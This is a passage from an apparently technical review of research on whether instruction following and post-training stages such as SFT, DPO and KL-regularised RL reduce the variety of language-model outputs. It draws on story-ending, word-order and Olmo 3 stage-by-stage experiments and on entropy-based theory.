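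The classifier cannot reliably rank good models. It passed only 86.8% of the human endings, which were correct by construction, so Mistral-7B's IFSM of 0.891 does not show that it follows instructions better than people do. The model's endings may be easier to recognise. When told that Jan was self-conscious, Mistral-7B began with "Jan's self-consciousness led her to hide", which repeats the wording of the question, while the human writer had Jan's face turn red. The classifier's verdicts track human ratings of compliance, but the two raters' compliance scores correlated at only 0.36. The classifier can separate FLAN-T5-small from Llama 3 8B, but it cannot reliably rank models whose scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

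### Conditions a model can meet without changing the story

Tu and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the across-instruction test in 2019, with a much weaker model. They trained a small network on five-sentence stories and gave it one feature of the last sentence as an extra input, such as its length, sentiment or verb. At test time they kept the first four sentences fixed and changed the feature. They generated each ending with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at every step and makes no random draws, so any difference between two endings came from the change in the feature.

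The model usually complied with the conditions it was given. For the 20 most common verbs, the requested verb appeared in at least 94% of continuations. The model hit a requested length exactly 70% of the time and came within one token 95% of the time. It was less reliable with sentiment, writing a positive continuation 96% of the time when asked for one but a negative continuation only 69% of the time. It was also asked to match frames, which are entries in a dictionary of event and concept types, such as "Arriving" or "Kinship". For 15 of the 20 frames listed in the paper's main results, it complied more than 90% of the time.

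Tu and colleagues compared these sets with two sets generated without a condition, one by beam search and one by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives their Self-BLEU scores, which are lower for more varied sets. The scores rise with the number of continuations, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Continuations per story | Beam search, no condition | Sampling, no condition | A different condition each time |
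|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.5 | 27.0 | 30.7 (sentiment) |
| 5 | 68.1 | 40.8 | 43.8 (sentence cluster) |
| 30 | 92.5 | 74.0 | 82.2 (length) |
| 100 | 96.2 | 85.6 | 72.1 (frame) |

Changing the condition always gave more variety than beam search alone, but in three of the four rows, random sampling with no condition gave even more. Only frames beat sampling, and part of their advantage may have come from the number of continuations, since low-temperature sampling starts to produce repeats over 100 draws.

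Length conditions did worst relative to sampling, even though the model met them quite well. It could often meet them by adding or dropping a few words, as in the earbuds story, whereas a sentence about arriving and one about family usually have to describe different things. High compliance therefore produces varied endings only if the conditions call for different endings, so a study that varies length will get a different result from one that varies events.

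People did not always prefer the more varied set of suggestions. Tu and colleagues showed online workers two sets of three continuations and asked which was more helpful for writing the next line. Beam search beat sampling by 43 votes to 16, although its sets were far less varied. A system that generated continuations for 100 sets of frames and kept the three most promising beat beam search by 30 to 18 and sampling by 38 to 18. It was about as varied as sampling, with a Self-BLEU of 25.8, compared with 23.8 for the sampled sets in that test. Workers probably preferred it to sampling because sampling produced more nonsense.

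### Two ways of enforcing conditions

*CHAE* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used more detailed conditions. Its model writes a story one sentence at a time, and for each sentence the user supplies the characters, their actions and their emotions. One story opens with a polite thief robbing people in a small town. When the next sentence was to include an angry man who wants to catch the thief, the model wrote that a man walked up and asked the thief to stop. When the researchers changed the man's emotion to joy and removed his action, the model wrote "The man who was supposed to stop him was a nice man."

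Wang and colleagues added two devices to make the model comply. One lets it copy words directly from the conditions into the story. The other is an extra training objective that rewards the model for representing each character's emotion correctly. They then removed the devices separately and together:

| Version | Distinct-1 | Emotions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both devices | 0.750 | 94.1% |
| Without copying | 0.754 | 87.9% |
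| Without emotion training | 0.732 | not reported |
| Without either | 0.735 | not reported |

Copying made the model more compliant but its wording very slightly less varied, which is a trade-off. Emotion training raised variety by about 0.018 whether or not the model could copy. The two methods of enforcing conditions therefore had opposite effects on variety in the same model. This makes sense because copying repeats the user's words in the story, while distinguishing fear from joy requires different words for each.

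These differences are small compared with the effect of the sampling settings. CHAE's distinct-1 ranged from about 0.58 when it searched for the most probable words to 0.750 at a temperature of 1.2. In the main comparison, BART, the plain language model underneath CHAE, scored 0.729 against CHAE's 0.750. The paper gives a temperature of 0.8 for all models, but CHAE's scores in that comparison are identical to those it got at 1.2 in the test of sampling settings. At 0.8 it scored 0.702, which is lower than BART. Unless BART also ran at 1.2, the comparison cannot show that conditions made the stories more varied.

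Distinct-1 measures word repetition and does not compare different continuations of the same opening. The high score for emotions also overstates overall compliance, since human judges found that only 65% of the sentences in CHAE's stories met their conditions.

### Four words in 24 orders

A much larger test changes only the order of a list of words. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) introduced Ordered CommonGen, in which a model must write a sentence that uses four given words in the order given. For "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", the sentence "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" complies. "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it" uses all four words but puts "frisbee" before "throws".

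The study took 192 sets of four words, put each set in all 24 possible orders and used six wordings of the instruction, which made 27,648 prompts for each of 36 models from 2024 or earlier. All the models ran with random sampling switched off or at a temperature of 0, so differences between the 24 sentences for a set came almost entirely from the prompt.

The test also has a control that the story-ending experiment lacked. Every model was given the same shuffled lists a second time, without the phrase "in the specified order". Any variety in that condition comes only from the shuffling, because the prompt didn't ask for a particular order. In each table cell, the first figure is from the version without the phrase and the second is from the version with it. Ordered coverage is the percentage of sentences that include all four words in the order given.

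| Model | Ordered coverage | Distinct sentences among the 24 | Overlap in wording (pairwise BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19% → 74% | 85% → 98% | 23.7 → 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23% → 53% | 72% → 87% | 29.3 → 20.0 |
| Gemini-Flash | 19% → 33% | 75% → 76% | 25.8 → 24.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 26% → 27% | 80% → 77% | 22.8 → 24.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20% → 20% | 99% → 99% | 10.9 → 11.3 |

The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached only about 75% ordered coverage. Many models repeated themselves when the order changed. Given "dock, dog, jump, water" under one of the six wordings, Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders.

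Mixtral-8x7B's results show why variety across instructions needs a baseline. The model had the highest share of distinct sentences and one of the lowest rates of ordered coverage, and asking for a particular order changed neither. Its sentences differed because the list looked different, whether or not the prompt asked it to follow the order. By the measure Hida and colleagues used, it would have looked like one of the most responsive models.

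Across the 36 models, compliance is only weakly related to variety. Models with higher ordered coverage had slightly less overlap in wording, with a correlation of about −0.28. The relation is far stronger when each model is compared with itself under the two instructions. The more a model's ordered coverage rose when the instruction asked for the order, the more its overlap fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. This second comparison removes differences between models that stay the same under both instructions. Both correlations were calculated from the published table.

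However, part of that relation is true by definition. Two sentences that use the same four words in two different orders cannot be identical, so any model that obeys both instructions must vary its wording, though it can keep the same meaning. Sakai and colleagues also scored similarity of meaning with BLEURT, a trained model that compares sentences. The change in that score correlates with the change in ordered coverage at about −0.86, but similarity of meaning fell in only 13 of the 36 models. They conclude that following the instructions makes sentences more varied in structure, but not necessarily in meaning.

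One of their experiments shows that the same model can comply more often while its sentences become less varied. They added an example to the prompt, in which the answer for "apple, place, tree, pick" was "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." Any four words in any order fit that template, so a model that copied it would always comply and would write almost the same sentence each time. Llama 3.1 405B went from 74% to 88% ordered coverage, while its overlap in wording rose from 12.5 to 14.7 and its similarity of meaning also rose. Llama 3.3 70B changed in the same way. Of the 36 models, 30 complied less often after seeing the example, and all 36 wrote sentences that were more alike.

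So the same models' output became more varied when they complied by building each sentence around the requested order, and less varied when they complied by filling in a template. An increase in compliance alone does not predict whether variety will rise or fall. For story endings, the equivalent template might be "It turned out just as Cindy had feared", which would suit many instructions that ask for a bad outcome.

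Sakai and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results cannot show whether post-training raised or lowered variety. In a small trial, base models failed to follow the instructions at all and often wrote nonsense.

### Experiments since 2025

No study published by December 2026 appears to repeat the story-ending experiment on newer models, keeping the context fixed, varying the instruction, and measuring both compliance and variety. Several come close. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of one OLMo model continue the same story openings, five times each, but never changed the instruction. Sui and colleagues drew 100 endings at each point they tested in a story, also without changing any condition.

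Two projects do change what the ending must respond to, but for other purposes. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), models rewrite a story's ending after an earlier event has changed. Three models, including Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, typically gave responses similar to one another's, so the researchers selected the 50 queries on which the responses differed most. This selection makes their data unsuitable for measuring variety. *DTO* (2026) sets a similar task but asks for an ending as close as possible to the original, so a model that wrote a varied set of endings would be failing to follow the instruction.

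*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variation in the scores of creative answers among the prompt, the model and repeated sampling with the same prompt. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency (the number of ideas in an answer), the figures were 4%, 51% and 34%. Instructions therefore had a large effect on how original the answers were but hardly any effect on how many ideas they contained. However, two answers with the same originality score can have nothing in common, and two with different scores can share most of their ideas, so these figures don't measure how much the texts themselves varied.

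Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, measured both kinds of variety in the texts themselves. They gave a recent open model, Gemma 4 31B, the same open-ended questions under different personas, which are short descriptions of a person placed in the prompt. They then calculated what they call separation:

separation = average distance between answers under different personas − average distance between answers under the same persona

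If the distance is based on cosine similarity, the expected separation for two personas is half the squared distance between their average embeddings. Sampling noise increases the distances between and within personas equally, so it cancels out. A model that ignored the persona would have a separation of about zero, however varied its answers were.

The separation was 0.068 with randomly chosen personas and 0.126 with personas that an automated search had pushed as far apart as possible. The Vendi score rose from 1.39 with no persona to 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with the most distant ones. At least 99% of the answers were valid with either set of personas, compared with 95% with no persona. So a current model produced more varied text when the conditions differed more, with no loss of valid answers. This only partly supports the argument that following conditions creates variety,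 because a persona does not require any particular content, and Moon and colleagues checked whether an answer was valid for the question, not whether it suited the persona.

Models may also resemble one another just because they all received the same prompt. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) deals with this by comparing stories by different models under identical prompts and under prompts that are similar but distinct:

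index = (distance under similar prompts − distance under identical prompts) / distance under similar prompts

If the distances were 0.50 and 0.40, the index would be 0.2, meaning that sharing a prompt brought the stories 20% closer together. The study applies this index to 51,240 stories by different models. The same division would work for one model's endings if two instructions for the same story replaced the two prompts.

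Repeating the story-ending experiment would take little compute, since ten endings for each of the 333 questions is only 3,330 sentences per model. Researchers could discard the endings that fail the instruction, set aside pairs of questions with the same right answer, match the remaining endings for length and calculate the separation for each story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) uses a language model to describe each story's theme, events and outcome separately, and scoring the outcomes in this way would show whether the plot had changed or only the wording. The 2024 table compares models that vary in size, age and training data, which makes differences in compliance hard to isolate. Testing one model at each stage of its training would avoid this problem.

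## Must better compliance reduce variety in theory?

The only unavoidable loss of variety is among responses to the same instruction, because a model that stops writing responses that break the instruction has fewer to choose from. Its variety across different instructions need not fall, and may have to rise. Theorists have derived several other losses, but these depend on how developers score responses, how closely training keeps the model to its starting point, and how the sampler picks tokens.

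### Dividing variety into two parts

The argument is easiest to follow in bits of entropy, which the Vendi score is based on. A uniform choice among 2 endings has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among 8 has 3 bits, and a choice among 32 has 5 bits. If some endings are more likely than others, the entropy is lower. In general, entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the ending the model writes.

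Suppose someone draws a condition C at random for a story context X, and the model writes an ending Y. For each condition c and ending y,

log 1/p(y | x) = log [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)] + log 1/p(y | c, x)

because p(y | c, x) cancels on the right. Averaging every term over the conditions and endings gives

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + H(Y | C, X)

The left side is the total variety of the endings to one context, with all instructions pooled. The last term is within-instruction variety. The middle term, mutual information, is how much knowing the instruction helps predict the ending. It measures across-instruction variety, excluding chance variation. It is zero if the model ignores the instruction, and it can't exceed the entropy of the instructions, which is 2 bits for four equally likely instructions.

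*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split to separate variety due to the prompts from variety due to the model. Plain entropy counts two paraphrases as different endings, so the paper replaces it with a version of the Vendi score, which turns the sum into a product. One example compares two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird. In the first set, the breeds vary although the prompts are similar. In the second, the same dog and bird appear in different scenes because the prompts differ. The ordinary Vendi score is higher for the varied scenes, but the score that accounts for the prompts is higher for the varied breeds.

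### A case with 32 endings

Take a story with four equally likely conditions. Eight endings meet each condition, and no ending meets two, so there are 32 endings in all. Five imaginary models compare as follows, with variety in bits:

| Model | Compliance | Total | Across instructions | Within an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the condition, picks uniformly from all 32 | 25% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
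| Ignores the condition, always writes the same ending | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it, picks uniformly from the right eight | 100% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Follows it, has one favourite per condition | 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Confuses the conditions, picks uniformly from a wrong eight | 0% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Perfect compliance limits variety within each instruction to 3 bits, because only eight endings are acceptable. A model that used to pick from all 32 must therefore lose 2 bits there, but it can gain 2 bits across instructions, which keeps the total at 5. The model with one favourite ending per condition has a total of only 2 bits. Compliance doesn't explain that difference, since the model with 5 bits also complies every time. A model that always wrote the same ending would gain variety by learning to follow the instructions.

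The cap on within-instruction variety falls gradually as compliance rises. At 90% compliance it is about 3.63 bits, and everything above 3 bits comes from endings that fail the condition. Quality-gated diversity doesn't capture this loss. By that measure, the model that picks from all 32 endings has 3 bits within an instruction, the same as the follower that picks uniformly.

Compliance sets a minimum for variety across instructions. At 90% compliance, a reader could identify the instruction from the ending nine times out of ten, which requires at least 1.37 bits of mutual information between instruction and ending. At 100% compliance, the mutual information must be the full 2 bits. This minimum exists only because no ending can meet more than one condition. If the same eight endings met all four conditions, a model that always complied could write the same mix of endings for every instruction,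 and its total variety could not exceed 3 bits.

Adding conditions to a single instruction also lowers the cap on variety. In *PROMPT2BOX*, Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) treat each prompt as a region that contains its valid answers, so the region for a romantic adventure story lies inside the region for a romantic story. Each added condition that isn't redundant shrinks the region. This follows logically, but it limits only how varied a model could be. If a model already wrote only one ending, it may write an equally narrow set with the added condition, or a different one, and only experiments can show which.

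High mutual information does not guarantee compliance. The model that confuses the conditions never complies, yet its endings depend on the instruction as much as a perfect follower's do, so the measure needs a separate compliance check. It also gives both perfect followers the same 2 bits. *UpSkill* (2026) trains a model to maximise the mutual information between its answers and a number that selects a strategy, which requires high variety overall and low variety for each number. A model with one fixed answer per number would fully meet that goal.

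One fixed answer per instruction is less of a limitation if something outside the model varies the instruction. Suppose a program draws one of eight plans at random and adds it to the user's instruction, and the model always writes the same ending for a given plan but a different ending for each of the eight. The model adds no randomness, but a user who doesn't see the plan still gets 3 bits of variety from one request. This is the theoretical basis for Geng and colleagues' claim that variety can come from following instructions. The method works only if the model can name eight different plans and carry out each one.

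### What reward training aims for

Nothing so far explains why a model would settle on one favourite. Much of the theory blames the goal of RL. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference model, is a KL divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the answers y that the trained model π writes. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

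where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem:

G(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why G is the solution, rewrite J in terms of it, which gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ G). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no model can do better than G itself. The odds between two answers are then

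G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

Suppose the reward is 1 if an ending meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. All compliant endings get the same reward, so their odds relative to one another stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The odds of any compliant ending relative to any failing one rise by a factor of exp(1/β), about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the reference is the model that picks from all 32 endings, this training raises its compliance from 25% to 99.99% and leaves it with 3 bits of variety within an instruction. At its optimum, a pass-or-fail reward therefore causes only the unavoidable loss of variety.

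Rewards that also grade style or quality can reduce variety among compliant endings. Suppose the eight compliant endings are equally likely at first, but one scores 1.0 and the other seven score 0.5. When β is 0.1, the gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the top-scoring ending over each of the others by e⁵, or about 148. At the optimum, the model writes that ending about 95% of the time, and its variety within the instruction drops from 3 bits to about 0.4. Compliance did not require this loss of 2.6 bits, because all eight endings comply.

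The same arithmetic magnifies mild preferences. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If raters choose one ending over another 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, so two endings that were equally likely before training end up at about 58 to 1.

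A weaker penalty strengthens both effects, so a developer who lowers β to enforce compliance also magnifies every difference in taste. With β at 1, the gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by only 1.65, but the pass-or-fail reward raises compliance to just 48% in the 32-ending case. A developer who adjusts only β therefore faces a trade-off, because β scales both rewards together. One who kept β at 1 and set the reward for compliance at 10 points would get 99.99% compliance and keep the factor for taste at 1.65.

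### The claim that collapse is the goal

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective itself often causes diversity collapse. With typical settings, they argue, a model would concentrate on one kind of answer even with unlimited computation and perfect optimisation. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³. Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times the probability of another, the trained model will too, whatever the value of β.

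*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimum, and the paper takes this as proof that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³ will never appear. The calculation by GX-Chen and colleagues is therefore the relevant one for observable variety, provided the rewards differ by that much relative to β.

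They also tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to print 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula explains only part of this, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the starting model's odds of 1 versus 2. A run that started with both answers in use and finished with one can't have ended at the optimum, so some of the collapse probably came from the training process rather than its goal.

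*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to reduce variety to the reward term itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper shows that, in an idealised model of learning, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly, so the ratio itself can grow exponentially. This matters for models such as Olmo 3, whose RL stage had no KL penalty. Without one, the average reward is equally high whether a model uses all eight compliant endings or only one. The objective therefore neither requires variety nor rules it out, and how much remains depends on the starting point and the course of training.

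Researchers disagree about whether the type of KL divergence causes the loss of variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that RL implicitly minimises a "reverse" KL divergence to its target, which leads a model to concentrate on some likely answers and neglect others. They propose starting from a different target, the original model with its incorrect answers filtered out and the relative odds of the correct ones preserved. For a pass-or-fail reward, this target is also the limit of G as β approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the type of divergence matters mainly when a model is too inflexible to match its target. A flexible model that reached the optimum would match the target under either type. The two accounts are compatible if real training stops short of the optimum, as the experiment with 1 and 2 suggests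 it does.

Both sides agree that a different target would keep more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that every answer above a quality threshold has the same probability at the optimum. They pick one good answer z that the reference model finds likely, and give every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

If y starts out 15 times less likely than z and β is 0.1, y receives 0.27 points more than z, which exactly cancels its disadvantage. With this change, the model in many runs learned to print 1 and 2 about equally often and still answered in the right format.

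Training Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat gave a less clear result. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after RL with a standard method called GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 with the new reward, depending on the type of KL penalty. These figures have standard errors of about 0.25. Variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under GRPO and to 0.186 or 0.193 under the new reward, so the new reward did not restore it. The experiments show that RL need not cause collapse on a simple task, but they don't yet show that a corrected reward removes it from ordinary writing.

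### A preference for familiar text

A compliance reward can be neutral between good endings, but people's judgements may not be. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found in other settings. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y) + noise

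where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, and the base model's probability π_ref stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, any positive α raises γ above 1 and sharpens the base model's distribution. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole endings instead of tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tie-breaker, so its effect is strongest in open-ended writing, where many answers are equally useful.

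To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that raters tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if the clearer answer is also more probable, part of α would reflect real quality. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 into γ to calculate how much variety a model will lose.

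A later paper, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This complicates the account, because if post-training worked by passing on the raters' taste, one might expect that taste to appear in the model's judgements too. The finding doesn't contradict the formula, which concerns only what the model writes, but it suggests that a model can become repetitive without coming to prefer repetitive text.

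Even raters with no such bias would not supply the information needed for variety. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the answers people prefer from the answers people write. By the formula for the optimum, training would reproduce the human mix of endings only if each ending's reward equalled β × log(p_H(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant, where p_H(y) is the share of people who write ending y. The reward would have to be high for endings that the reference model writes less often than people do. A rater who picks the better of two endings doesn't indicate how often people or the model write either one.

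All these losses depend on the size of β, on differences in reward between acceptable answers, and on data that record which answer is better but not how often each should appear. None of them follows from the requirement to comply. DPO is based on the same formula, so the argument also applies to DPO to the extent that its training reaches the optimum.

### Why sampling cannot easily restore variety

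A trained model may still give some probability to every good ending, but sampling differently to recover the rare ones usually produces bad text. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. It defines validity as the probability that an answer is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of different valid answers divided by the number that exist. Both range from 0 to 1. In the 32-ending case, a model that picks uniformly from the eight valid endings scores 1 on both, so the definitions don't force a trade-off. The trade-off comes from two faults in the probabilities that models assign to tokens.

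One fault is that a model can rank a word that doesn't fit above one that does, so no cutoff keeps all the fitting words and only those. Suppose the words that could come next are "barked", "slept" and "sang", but the model ranks "the" third, above "sang". Keeping the top two words excludes "sang", and extending the cutoff to include it also lets in "the".

Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B a story task and tried candidate next tokens one at a time. After each candidate, the model finished the text with its most likely tokens, and the candidate counted as valid if a judge model found the result acceptable. As they included more tokens from the model's ranking, starting at the top, the share that were valid soon dropped sharply, but more valid tokens still appeared far down the ranking. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did only slightly better.

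Small losses at each step compound. If a cutoff discards a fifth of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the valid texts remain within reach. Helping the model with only the first two steps increased variety. When the researchers restricted those steps to tokens that the judge had marked valid, the average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for sampling with no cutoff. The spread around each average was about 0.13, so the gain was far from uniform.

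The other fault is in the shape of the probabilities, and it causes trouble even when every valid word is ranked above every invalid one. If a text has ten choices, each with two valid words at the top of the ranking, and every word is a tenth as likely as the one above it, about 90% of generated texts will be valid. There are 1,024 valid texts, but probability is spread so unevenly among them that their effective number is only about 21. A temperature of about 3.3 would make each word half as likely as the one above it. That would raise the effective number of valid texts to about 580, but only 6% of generated texts would be valid, because the many invalid words further down would gain probability too.

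Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for probabilities that fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. Requiring high validity while adjusting only the temperature makes diversity shrink exponentially with the number of choices. As the required validity approaches 100%, each choice at least halves diversity.

They confirmed that the two faults can occur separately by asking Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. At each step, they told the sampler how many tokens were valid, but not which ones. That was enough for perfect validity and perfect diversity, because the model ranked all the valid tokens at the top. The sampler could keep only those tokens and use a high temperature to even out their probabilities. The model's order was right, and only the shape of its distribution was wrong. On a task with random digits, the same help did not immediately restore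 variety.

States and digits suit this test because every valid answer should be equally likely. In stories, a strange but acceptable ending doesn't have to be as common as a good one, so falling short of uniform variety is not always a fault. The proofs also apply only to samplers that drop low-ranked tokens or change the temperature. A sampler with separate information about which tokens lead to valid text could avoid the conflict.

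Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They measure coverage by the probability a model assigns to text written by people. In base models from 2025 or earlier, the randomness at each step grew as the text got longer, and so did errors. Cutting off unlikely tokens reduced errors but also reduced coverage, as did instruction tuning. Greater scale helped little. At the rate they estimated for ordinary text, a tenfold improvement would take about ten billion times as much data.

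They then prove that a model can reduce its randomness to the right level without losing any coverage. The procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after it is likely to be. It assumes a second model that can forecast this accurately, and it requires too much computation to be practical. The trade-off at the sampling stage is therefore not inevitable either, although nobody has a practical way to avoid it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training each contribute to the faults in order and shape.

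## Which stage of training reduces variety?

In the open models that researchers have traced stage by stage, most of the loss of variety occurs during SFT or DPO, and the final RL stage changes little on average. Which of the two reduces variety more depends on the fine-tuning examples, the measure of variety and how researchers prompt the base model. One experiment skipped both stages and used RL alone to train a base model to follow instructions. The model got better at following instructions and kept nearly all its variety, but it was still much less reliable at following them than a finished assistant.

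*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares models after SFT with models that have also gone through RL from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. On summarisation, the RL models wrote less varied text, both in repeated summaries of one text and across summaries of different texts. On instruction following, there was no meaningful difference in variety. Because the comparison starts from the SFT model, it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Measuring the whole loss requires a comparison with the base model.

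Identifying which stage reduces variety requires a copy of the model saved after every stage. The developers of the leading models do not release these copies, so the evidence below comes from open models, most with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and contested questions. The versions were the base model and models from three lines of training. The Think line had SFT, DPO and RL, and its SFT examples all came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and had further SFT on about 2.2 million examples, then its own DPO and RL. The Instruct SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and contained no written-out reasoning. The six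 RL-Zero models were trained with RL directly from the base model.

The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance. The stories respond to prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from an online forum.

| Line and tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
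| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The SFT figure for Instruct reflects two stages of training. Think's SFT cut variety to 38% of the base level, and Instruct's additional SFT then raised it to 62%. SFT therefore produced both the largest loss and the largest recovery of variety in the study. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the examples, since two related teacher models cover a narrower range of answers than a wider set of sources. They also warn that retraining a collapsed model might raise its variety whatever the new examples are. The two SFT stages differed in their starting point and in whether the examples contained reasoning, so the study can't isolate the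 effect of the number of teachers.

DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think. One explanation is that Think's answers were already nearly alike before DPO. In that case, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair would both resemble what the model would write anyway, so training on the difference would change little. Instruct's DPO data also included extra pairs, some judged by GPT models, which may have contributed to its larger drop.

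The averages don't show how much the results differed between tasks. For Instruct, DPO removed 53% of the base model's variety on CNN/DailyMail news summaries but only 2% on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests. On the four most open-ended sets of prompts (stories, WildBench, the general instructions in Alpaca and the contested topics in PRISM), SFT accounted for 47 to 65 points of Instruct's loss and DPO for 2 to 15. SFT was the main source of the loss on open-ended writing in both lines.

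RL had a small effect on variety on average, but on the school mathematics test GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. This was probably because the reward pushed the model towards its most reliable way of solving each problem. In Think, RL raised variety slightly on most tasks.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The table shows the loss of variety in one task, story writing. For each version, it gives the Vendi score for 16 stories, the mean embedding distance, the EAD score for wording, and how often a GPT-4.1 mini judge chose that version's stories over the base model's.

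| Version | Vendi score | Embedding distance | EAD | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | 0.540 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 2.9 | 0.240 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 0.205 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 0.199 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.2 | 0.276 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 0.225 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 0.202 | 0.79 | 97.3% |

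Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven different ones. Sixteen from a finished assistant were equivalent to fewer than three, but the judge nearly always preferred them. SFT produced most of the loss of variety and most of the gain in judged quality. Language-model judges are an imperfect guide to fiction, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, but small errors of taste can't explain a 97% preference.

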